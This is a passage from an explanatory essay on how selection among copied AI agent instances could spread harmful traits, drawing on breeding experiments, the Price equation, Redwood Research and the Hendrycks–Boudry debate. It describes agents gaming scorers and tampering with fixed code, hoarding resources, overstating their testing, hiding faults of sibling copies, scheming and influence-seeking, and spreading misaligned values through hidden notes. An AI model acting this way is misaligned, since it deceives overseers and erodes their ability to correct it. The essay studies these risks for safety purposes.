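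If gaming has already spread, the operator needs a lineage without it to return to. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. Two evolved programs scored well because they kept everything, and the scoring code did not check the memory limit. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and tested them again. In a later search, the final program had altered code meant to stay fixed. The researchers discarded it and went back to an earlier program from a different lineage, which had left that code intact only by accident. A company that keeps only its current best agents may have no other lineage to return to, and by the time it discovers the problem, those agents may have been working for customers for months.

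## Traits that help one instance at the expense of others

An agent can also raise its score by doing its job well and making the other agents' jobs harder. A coding agent might occupy the shared test servers for hours, submit a fix that a teammate had mostly worked out, or rush out changes that others have to repair. Its record looks good, while the harm appears in other agents' records or isn't recorded at all.

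*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem among scientists. A scientist contributes directly, through experiments and papers, and indirectly, by helping or hindering colleagues. Hiring committees mostly count direct contributions. In focus groups, researchers described delaying reviews of competitors' papers and misreporting findings to mislead rivals. Similar behavior can evolve among agents that don't understand they are competing. In Tierra, a simulated world of very simple programs described in a later section, parasites evolved that used other programs' copying code.

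Ranking also rewards an agent for hindering others, because it moves up when they do worse. The effect is small if the company ranks all 1,000 agents together, since one agent can hinder only a few others, but much larger if the company copies the best agent in each team.

### Selection within and between teams

Suppose that 12 agents work in three teams of four and that some of them hoard the test servers. In a team without hoarders, each agent completes 10 tasks a week. Hoarding lets an agent complete three more tasks a week, but each of its three teammates then completes two fewer, so the team's output falls by three.

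| Team | Hoarders | Tasks per hoarder | Tasks per other agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 8 | 37 |
| B | 2 | 11 | 6 | 34 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4 | 31 |

The top scorer in every team is a hoarder, but the team with the most hoarders completes the fewest tasks. If the company fills each team with copies of that team's top scorer, all 12 agents hoard, each completes 7 tasks, and the total number of completed tasks falls from 102 to 84. If the company instead replaces all three teams with copies of team A, the total rises from 102 to 111.

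The Price equation can separate the two effects. With teams of equal size, its selection term splits into

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_team(w, z)],

where w is an agent's number of successors, z is its trait value, and W and Z are the averages of w and z in each team. The first part is selection between teams. The second is selection within teams, averaged over all of them. If agents leave successors in proportion to the tasks they complete, selection between teams lowers the share of hoarders by 1.5 percentage points, while selection within teams raises it by 12.3. Hoarders therefore increase from 50% to about 61% of the population.

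Selection between teams is weak here because the teams are fairly similar. If each team consisted of copies of a single agent, every team would have either four hoarders or none. Hoarders would complete 7 tasks each and the others 10, so even individual scores would favour restraint. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, give the general condition, known as Hamilton's rule: helpful behaviour spreads if

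rb > c,

where c is its cost to the individual, b is the benefit to others, and r is how closely the individual is related to them. For agents, r can stand for how much likelier teammates are to share a habit than agents picked at random. It is close to 0 in randomly formed teams and 1 in teams of identical copies. Not hoarding costs an agent 3 tasks and gains its teammates 6, so restraint spreads if r is above one half.

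### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders face this problem because hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, breeders traditionally kept breeding hens in individual cages and selected them for egg production. This method therefore did not account for how a hen would affect others in a shared cage.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reported an experiment that selected whole cages instead. Starting in 1982, Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The hens survived about twice as many days of the year (348 instead of 169) and laid about 30% more eggs per day, so longer lives account for most of the extra eggs. Most of the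 improvement in survival came by the third generation.

By the end, the selected hens died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died. This control group doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages that year, so better conditions could explain part of the improvement.

The abstract of Muir's 1996 paper mentions only a group-selected line of hens and an unselected control. Popular accounts add a line bred from the best individual layers. ProSocial World (2016) describes a photograph of three plucked hens whose six cagemates had been killed. Muir and colleagues later wrote that individually selected hens laid fewer eggs, pecked each other extensively and died more often.

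*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment in which researchers bred two lines of quail for higher weight. In the first line, they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight. In the second, they also counted its effect on its cagemates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the first line gained no weight and its deaths increased by 0.32 per hatch, while the second line gained 0.52 grams per hatch. Both figures are only about twice their stated uncertainty.

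In a later experiment, Muir and colleagues selected individual quail by the same calculation in two populations and varied only which birds shared a cage. The calculation used relatives' weights as well as the bird's own, so when half-siblings lived together, it also reflected how well the whole cage was doing. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the half-sibling cages and by 0.13 grams in mixed cages, and mortality was lower in the half-sibling cages (6.6% against 8.5%). A company could try something similar by building teams from copies of one agent.

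### Cell lineages within one body

Scientific American quotes the biologists E. O. Wilson and David Sloan Wilson's general rule that adaptation at any level "tends to be undermined by natural selection at lower levels". Cancer is an example. All the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, much as instances descend from one checkpoint, and the cells diverge as they accumulate mutations. A mutation that makes a cell divide more often, or survive when it should die, gives it more descendants.

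Biologists call the growth of such a lineage clonal expansion. It is common and often harmless. In many older people, a noticeable share of blood cells comes from a single mutated stem cell, but most never develop blood cancer. A lineage that acquires further mutations, however, can escape the body's limits on growth and become a cancer. It then takes space and nutrients from other cells and may kill the body it depends on. The National Geographic podcast episode *The problem with superchickens* discusses cancer alongside the hens as a case in which the most successful individuals do the most harm.

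The comparison between cells and AI instances is limited, partly because operators have more control over their agents than a body has over its cells. Cells divide by themselves, but an agent in an operator's population multiplies only when the operator copies it. A harmful habit therefore spreads only by chance or because the operator's choices favour it. The operator can also stop a whole team and restore an earlier checkpoint, while a body can't return its cells to an earlier state.

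In other respects, AI instances could be harder to control than cells. Animals have evolved defences against cheating cells, including a life cycle that restarts from a single cell, but a new team of agents has only the defences that people build. Agents can also change much faster than cells because they learn from every task. A cancer nearly always dies with its host, but a company can copy an agent that has damaged one team into every other team.

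### When users imitate whoever does best

The simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, in which users imitate more successful peers, also shows how much group size matters. It has 512 users, three language models and two attitudes, Selfish and Collective. Each user's model writes a strategy in plain language, then turns it into a program. Users meet in random groups of 4 or 64, and their programs play one of three games for 20 rounds.

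In the public goods game, players choose whether to contribute one unit, and everyone in the group receives an equal share of twice the total. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that recovers only if enough of them hold back.

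The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 rounds of imitation, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total reward and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with the Collective attitude | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
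| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

Selection between groups probably explains the difference. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users, who do well enough for others to imitate them. A group of 64 will almost never be all Collective. More generally, when groups are formed at random, a quarter of the population's variation is between groups if they have four members, but less than 2% is if they have 64.

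The attitudes don't fully determine how the models behave. In the common resource game with groups of four, another 41% of users had Gemini with the Selfish attitude, yet welfare was 91%. Gemini's strategies managed the resource well in small groups regardless of the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even its Collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare.

These results show where imitation leads, but not how quickly. Even the largest possible difference in reward makes a user only 73% likely to switch, and 2,000 rounds at one per week would take 38 years. The players are anonymous and cannot communicate, whereas real agents might negotiate or recognise free riders. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) are also small.

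*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) simulated much simpler learning agents and also found that cooperation broke down as groups grew. The agents could either forage for wild plants or tend a crop by watering and weeding it. Farming developed only in groups of up to about five, because in larger groups too many agents ate the crop without tending it.

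### Agents that do well alone

Companies often test agents one at a time, as breeders did with hens in single cages. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when agents selected this way have to work together. They bred small neural networks with 82 weights, each tested alone in an arena, to find a chemical and stay near it. Every ten generations, they put 1,024 copies of the best network in one arena, where each copy released the same chemical.

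In the run described in most detail, individual performance soon levelled off, but collective performance peaked around generation 500 and then fell back to about its level at generation 100. Collective performance played no part in selection, so nothing prevented this decline.

Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* that incentives for individual variation worked against the collective interest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's 2024 version, in which the group did best when the copies differed most in how much of the chemical they collected. Both versions link the decline in collective performance to a weaker connection between the networks' sensors and movements. But in the 2024 results, a weaker connection usually went with better collective performance in later generations (the average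 correlation over ten runs was −0.41). The evidence that individual tests can miss a collective decline is clearer than the evidence for what caused it.

It is also not an example of selection among diverging instances. All 1,024 copies had the same weights, and their behaviour differed only because of their positions and recent experience.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can also harm people outside the population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

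The table shows results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. Another language model judged which messages were misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
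| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou report a 189% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama became more popular there while spreading less disinformation, so success with an audience doesn't always require deception.

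El and Zou selected among messages and trained a single model on the winners; they did not copy instances. Selection among instances could favour the same habits if an operator copied the agents with the highest sales.

### Scoring teams instead of individuals

Muir's solution was to select groups, and Tiokhin and colleagues suggest giving group results more weight in science. The company could copy or stop whole teams based on their output. Selection would then no longer favor hoarding the test servers if hoarding reduced teammates' output by more than it raised the hoarder's.

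Scoring agents by team usually slows selection. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, copying the top tenth raised the average score by 3.5 points. If the company instead forms 100 random teams of ten and copies the best ten teams, the gain is only about 1.1 points, because good and bad agents largely cancel out within each team. If each team consists of ten copies of one agent and teammates' luck is independent, the gain is about 6.5 points, because averaging removes luck but not skill. But the company then starts with 100 different agents instead of 1,000, and keeping only ten lineages soon uses up the variety among them.

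Muir and colleagues warn that selecting whole families leads to inbreeding, which quickly reduces a population's variety and so limits later progress. They calculate that in their quail, giving the group 20% of the weight in the selection criterion would have been nearly as effective as selecting whole groups. A company could similarly combine each agent's score with its team's, but the right weights would depend on how strongly the agents affect each other.

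Shared scores also protect free riders, because an agent that does little gets copied along with its hard-working teammates. Selection between teams removes it only if its team does noticeably worse. Learning only from the team's average score could add to the problem, since an agent in a team of ten would receive a tenth of the credit for its own work. Building each team from copies of one agent reduces the problem for selection, because a lineage that avoids work then lowers its own score in every position on the team.

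Team members would also have a common interest in hiding each other's mistakes. If agents review their teammates' code, they could raise the team's score by approving everything. Reviewers would have less reason to do this if their own copying did not depend on the team's score. Tiokhin and colleagues add that larger cooperative groups can harm competing groups more effectively, so teammates might hoard servers from other teams instead of from each other. Team scores would not help the audiences in El and Zou's experiment, because a whole sales team can gain by misleading customers.

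Some conflicts have simpler solutions. A limit on server time stops instances from hoarding it, regardless of what the company scores. Tiokhin and colleagues give the example of professional hockey, where many players didn't want to wear helmets because they feared losing their competitive edge, until the league required everyone to wear one.

The company could also measure an agent's effect on its teammates directly. Hockey coaches use a statistic called plus-minus to compare how the team does with a player on and off the ice. With software, the company can make a cleaner comparison by saving the state of a whole team, running it on the same tasks with and without a particular agent, and repeating the test to average out luck. In the example above, replacing team A's hoarder with a non-hoarding agent would raise the team's output from 37 to 40 tasks, even though the hoarder had the highest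 score of all 12 agents.

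## Traits that help an instance get copied, and who does the selecting

In the cases so far, harmful traits spread because the company's score rewarded them. A trait can also spread because it helps an agent get copied in some way the score doesn't measure. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what such selection would do to human minds if engineers could scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer.

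### Copied minds that pay for their own copies

Hanson calls such a model an upload. A technician could save an upload's state and load it into a second computer. The two minds would start out identical and then diverge with experience, much like two instances started from one checkpoint.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, and she might agree even if the copy must start out in debt for its hardware. If a few uploads reason like this and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of one person.

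Copying spreads values along with skills. Hanson argues that human values evolve too slowly to keep up with a changing world, because a few centuries contain only about a dozen generations. Copying removes this limit and passes on values much more reliably than parents do. The values of the few original uploads who would work for the lowest wages, and who enjoy life even when it is hard, would soon dominate. After that, values would evolve further only as they drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. Instances that learn on the job would develop new differences much sooner.

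Over the long term, selection favours whatever pays for copies, which for uploads is the lineage's return on its investments. Hanson expects uploads that are shy about copying to lose out, but also those that make copies just because they like having many. For example, suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One spends everything on copies, and its wealth grows by 5% per round. The other spends half on copies and half on training, and its wealth grows by 8% per round. The first lineage has twice as many copies at the start, but the second overtakes it after about 25 rounds.

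Investors would speed this up by lending to the uploads most likely to repay, who tend to have the most extreme and pliable values. The investors would deliberately select for repayment, and the changes in values would be a by-product. For instance, Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who regard the end of one copy as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party.

The company pays for copies of its coding agents, because the agents own nothing and can't borrow. A trait can therefore help an agent get copied only by affecting how people or software spend the company's budget.

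### Copies that the score doesn't explain

The Price equation gives a way to check whether this is happening. Let ŵ be the number of successors that an agent would have if the company went by its score alone, and let u be the difference between that number and the number of successors it really has. The effect of selection on a trait z is then

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = Cov(ŵ, z)/w̄ + Cov(u, z)/w̄.

The first term is the effect of the score, including any gaming of it. The second is the effect of everything else that gets an agent copied or kept.

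Suppose half of the 1,000 agents write code that only they can maintain, but score no better than the others. Each round, the company plans to stop the lower-scoring half of each group and replace them with copies of the survivors. But managers save some agents they can't do without, so 60% of the hard-to-replace agents survive, compared with 50% of the others. After one round, 55% of all agents write code that only they can maintain, and after ten rounds about 86% do. The first term is zero throughout, so the company can't detect the change from the scores alone. It would discover the problem only by comparing agents with equal scores and checking which habits predict survival.

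Each manager's decision in this example is reasonable, and selection happens even if no agent wants to survive. An agent that did want to survive could look for such opportunities.

### Patterns that bring about their own selection

The behavioural selection model applies similar reasoning to the inside of a single AI. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses it to predict what motives an AI will end up with. The unit of selection is a cognitive pattern, which is a computation inside the AI that influences its behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, so a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. Applying the model involves drawing a causal graph from a pattern's actions, through test results and rewards, to the pattern's influence on the deployed AI.

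Very different motives can do about equally well in training:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- A schemer has some long-term goal and wants to be selected as a means to it.
- A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing reviewers, can add up to the same behaviour.

Selection on behaviour can't separate schemers from fitness-seekers, so other factors decide which one emerges. A schemer reasons that it should seek selection only while doing so serves its long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might fade because training never exercises it, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

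The basic model covers training followed by release. If agents keep learning after release, selection continues, so one has to ask which patterns will have the most influence at a specific time, such as after three months of work. A pattern in one of the company's agents could gain influence through selection among instances if the company copies that agent. It could also gain influence without such selection, because reviewers' reactions strengthen it or because the agent writes it into notes that other agents read.

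Redwood Research pays particular attention to influence-seekers, fitness-seekers that will give up reward to shape what the AI does in deployment. It compares them with reward-seekers using "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated container. An AI that cares only about reward on the current task should give itself the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker would behave well to stay in use. If developers keep removing AIs that fail such tests, they may be left with AIs that have the intended values, with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer. Ofria's test in Avida had a similar effect, although the programs knew nothing about the test.

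An influence-seeker among the company's agents might try to become indispensable. It might also keep quiet about faults in the work of another instance of itself, because reporting them could lead the company to stop both. Redwood Research expects influence-seekers to care mostly about the period over which selection acts, which here might be the time until the next round of copying, so the agent would not necessarily want long-term power. But Redwood worries that longer-term goals could take over when such an AI reflects on what it wants or has little more influence to gain in the short term.

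These are idealised types. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all, and expects real motives to be mixed. An influence-seeker that does the same work as an honest agent, and hides everything else, gets the same number of copies, so copying by score neither removes it nor makes it more common. Selection among instances adds to the danger only if the influence-seeker's motive leads it to do something that earns extra copies, such as overstating its results or making itself hard to replace.

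### Values that spread through shared memory

An agent's values may also change while it works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen, one of which is that the agent draws the wrong lessons from its tasks. Developers can choose training tasks with an AI's values in mind, but an employer assigns whatever work needs doing. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

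An agent might also rethink its goals, for instance when being helpful conflicts with being harmless. It could settle the conflict by ranking one above the other, or by adopting a simpler principle that seems to cover both. The essay calls this "value systematisation", a term from Richard Ngo, whose main example is people who start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. An agent with lasting memory can save these conclusions.

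Finally, values can pass from one instance to another through shared memory or shared training. The three processes can build on each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit that appears only in one type of task, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass the goal to other instances through its notes.

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values are especially likely to spread through memory. An AI that wants to influence the distant future has a reason to give later instances the same goal, unlike one that only wants to finish today's task. Mallen imagines an AI that objects to its developer's treatment of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a note, in a memory format people can't read, that makes later instances care more. As these notes accumulate,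 a disposition that was rare at release could become common and strong enough to motivate sabotage. Tests before release might miss it because developers can't reproduce months of notes in advance.

Selection can also act on ideas that agents pass on in notes, even if nobody copies an agent. Suppose 20 agents read each note before it falls out of use, and each agent has a 4% chance of repeating the idea in a new note that another 20 agents will read. Each note then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the idea dies out. If the chance is 6%, each note leads to 1.2 new ones, and after ten rounds there are about six notes for every original. An agent that wanted an idea to spread could raise the chance by marking the note as important.

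The same arithmetic applies to a tip about the build system, and agents have more reason to reread and copy a tip if it is useful. The same is true of notes that encourage a quick shortcut, so shortcuts may spread through shared memory sooner than long-term ambitions do. Mallen calls the risk speculative, since there are no clear examples of it and it isn't known whether the values would spread through notes, shared documents or continued training. Some kinds of continued training would not spread them easily. For example, if people decide which behaviour to reinforce, an agent can't directly write its views into the next version.

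In the closest real cases, people do the copying. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on "spiral personas", characters that chatbots have taken on with some users. These personas tend to persuade users to call them up in many chats, to share "seed prompts" that let other people do the same, and to post descriptions of the persona online. The essay adds that where language models are known to have tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing a persona that valued its own survival or replication. This evidence fits Mallen's argument, but it doesn't show how much faster such personas spread than others, and people are more likely to notice a persona that gets its users to post about it.

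In these cases, users decided what to pass on. Whether that makes them breeders depends on what breeding requires, which is the main disagreement in the debate about AI and natural selection.

### Natural selection or domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition is already exposing AI to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, who criticise the argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it as follows. Many AI systems exist, they differ in fitness, and people keep and copy some of their features more than others, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or where individuals return favours, and these are unlikely to exist between people and far more capable AIs.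 Hendrycks therefore expects advanced AI to become selfish and seek dominance.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's dimensions to argue that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people with foresight do the selecting and can select for obedience, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over reproduction and points out that dog breeders select ruthlessly against attacks on people. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised.

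The word "selfish" causes some of the confusion. Biologists call a gene selfish if its effects help it spread, whatever they are. In this sense, the genes for a poodle's fluffy coat are selfish, because people breed fluffy poodles, but this doesn't make the poodle selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people supports only the biological sense of the word, which is harmless.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't explain where new variation would come from, given that computers copy data almost perfectly. This part of their reply is weaker when instances diverge, because the company's agents learn, and learning produces differences that no engineer planned. Lineages still mix when the company copies a single lesson from one agent to others, but then the lessons themselves compete to spread.

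Boudry and Friederich say that AIs reproducing without supervision, which they call "going feral", would be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree, and in *Evolvable AI* they make nearly the same distinction between supervised and unsupervised reproduction with their breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They expect selfish replication in an ecosystem to lead to cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has even in very simple digital worlds such as Tierra. Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think current development is drifting from the breeder scenario toward the ecosystem one. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections.

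Müller and colleagues object that domestication assumes central control, but when anyone can download and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. Boudry replies that this has been normal throughout history. Countless farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds, often without a plan. Having many selectors also makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve in one direction, as the variety of dogs shows.

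This answer works for traits that selectors disagree about. If ten teams in the company each choose their own agents, one may end up with cautious agents and another with fast ones. But agents that exaggerate how well they have tested their work may look better to all ten teams, and then having many selectors doesn't stop that trait from spreading.

Another objection is that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for engagement, and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry answers that people are still breeding these AIs for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

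That is a fair point about who is to blame, but it doesn't affect the result. Suppose the company tests its agents once, before deployment, and removes nine tenths of those that pester users. In each round after that, pestering agents leave 1.5 times as many successors as the others because people use them more. After six rounds, the ratio of pestering agents to other agents is higher than it was before the test. If the company repeated the test every round, pestering agents would soon disappear. Domestication therefore requires selection for docility to continue, and to be at least as strong as any selection against it.

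The objection about intelligence is that people will select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on having more of that ability than the AI does. By contrast, people bred animals and plants for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect how easy the organisms are to control. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and these now far outplay the best humans without being any harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

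Chess is a convenient example because playing better doesn't give a program any influence over the people who decide whether to keep it. A coding agent, however, explains its work to its reviewers, so the ability that makes it better at its job may also make it better at persuading them. This makes the reviewers' judgement a less reliable basis for selection, though it doesn't give the agent a drive for dominance.

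### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, the journal PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's arguments with a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. For example, to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. At that failure rate, 1,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day would together fail about once a day. Müller and colleagues add that the problem is worse because usefulness and controllability conflict.

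In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but points out that breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. However, a hidden fault can spread further through copying than through breeding. If a company copies an agent 1,000 times without noticing a fault, every copy has that fault. A breeder who misses a fault in one dog doesn't get a thousand identical dogs, because each puppy is a new combination of its parents' genes.

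The two sides also disagree about how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues argue that if some experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst case. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction. These experiments are more relevant to AI outside an operator's control than to the company. Boudry responds that excessive caution can also do great harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

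Their disagreement about deception matters most for a population of instances. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people. Boudry thinks most apparent deception by language models is imitation of human stories. He argues that a biological deceiver gains offspring by deceiving, whereas a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In the earlier essay, he wrote that deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if deceptiveness was heritable and increased fitness in the environment where selection takes place.

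The 1,000-agent company could meet all of these requirements. It copies agents based on their scores. If an agent scores higher because it overstates how much testing it did, and its copies inherit the habit, deception gets it copied more, even if the habit first came from imitating people. Boudry's premise is reasonable for a frozen model whose identical copies chat with a million users, but it fails when instances differ and the company copies them based on results. He also argues that deception lowers fitness because developers retrain models that deceive. In the company, that holds only if it catches deceptive agents often enough to cancel their advantage.

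### Who sets the criterion for the 1,000 agents

Breeder selection combines two kinds of control, over the criterion and over copying. A company can keep one and give up the other.

| What the company keeps and copies | Who sets the criterion in practice | Who carries out the copying | A habit that could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents whose work managers have read and approved | Managers | The company | Flattering managers |
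| Agents that employees use most | Employees, each for their own reasons | The company | Leaving loose ends that bring people back |
| Agents that bring in most revenue | Customers, through what they buy | The company | Promising too much |
| Agents with the best automated score, which no one reviews | Whoever once wrote the scoring code | Software | Anything that the code fails to check |
| Agents that other agents recommend | The agents | Software | Favouring one's own copies |

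When the company copies agents according to usage, people still make every choice, but nobody is trying to change the population. An employee opens whichever agent seems most convenient that morning. Darwin called a similar process unconscious selection. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* explains that unconscious selection has no specific goal and can go on without human oversight, unlike methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal under strict control. Darwin thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication. Usage-based copying therefore has a precedent among domesticated species. This supports Boudry, but it also shows that people can change a population considerably without meaning to.

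Selecting agents by revenue gives the company less control over which traits get copied, because customers reward what persuades them at the time of purchase. If an agent promises features that don't exist, the sale counts this month, but the complaints arrive later and may be recorded by another department. The company can still change the rule, for instance by subtracting refunds, but only if someone notices the problem.

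An automated score applies a criterion that somebody set earlier. As long as people compare its results with what they want and correct it, they are still selecting, as a breeder does. Boudry makes this point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people chose the benchmarks. But people also wrote its check for invented tool use, and one of the agents defeated that check. When nobody reviews the score, selection works more as it did in Spiegelman's test tube, where people set the conditions and whatever copied fastest took over.

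Rana and Singh propose assessing how capable the whole system around a model is of evolving, as well as the model's own capabilities. For the company, this assessment could start with how much of the variation in agents' copy counts is explained by their scores, how often a person checks the criterion against the work itself, and what share of copying decisions no person sees. These are matters of degree, and a deployment could move from breeder selection toward undirected selection without anyone deciding it should.

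Selection most directly favours getting copied, rather than doing good work, when agents choose which agents to copy. An operator might allow this to save managers' time, for example by letting lead agents pick the saved state from which each new helper starts. Suppose the operator replaces all its agents each round, and a randomly chosen lead picks each replacement. Most leads choose among lineages in proportion to how common they are. Leads from one lineage do this 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time they choose a copy of themselves, perhaps only because its style of work looks right to them. While that lineage is rare, it grows by about 10% per round. It would go from 1% of the population to half in about 48 rounds, even if its work were no better than average.

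## What artificial life research says about how far such evolution would go

The Price equation and the breeder's equation describe how existing traits spread, but they can't predict which new traits would appear if an operator kept copying its best agents for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The best evidence on such long runs comes from artificial life, a field that builds systems with some of the basic properties of living things, mostly in software. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that researchers in this field want to know what conditions living systems need to emerge, and whether an artificial process can be as creative as natural evolution. In many experiments, they fill a simulated world with programs that copy themselves, then measure how many kinds of program coexist, how long each lasts, how complex the programs become and whether new kinds keep appearing.

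### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, one of the earliest of these worlds, as a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself and placed it in the empty memory. The program and its copies took turns on the processor. Once they filled about 80% of the memory, the system began to delete programs, mostly starting with old ones and those that made many errors. It also flipped bits at random, so copies sometimes differed from their originals. The programs had no set task and received no score, so a program's success depended only on how much processor time and memory it obtained for its copies.

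The programs found their own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns. In one mutant, a single flipped bit created a false end marker partway through. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and left the rest, including the copying code, out of its offspring. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code, so these shorter programs survived by using a neighbour's copying code to copy themselves.

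Various runs produced a series of responses to these parasites.

| Type of program | Instructions | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | By running a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code, which the first parasites could not exploit for long |
| New parasite | 51 | By getting around the hosts' resistance |
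| Hyper-parasite | 80, of which 19 differed from the ancestor's | With its own code, and by taking over the processors of parasites that ran it |
| Social program | 61 | Only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | By intercepting control as it passed between social programs |

The parasites competed with their hosts for space but did not damage them directly. When hosts became rare, most parasites could no longer find copying code nearby and died out, which let the hosts recover. The hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites. The population then became so uniform that neighbours were usually close relatives, and Ray suggests this allowed cooperation to evolve, as Hamilton's rule would predict.

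Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. A full memory held about 375 programs, and the ancestor needed about 813 instructions to copy itself, so a few million instructions allowed only around ten rounds of reproduction.

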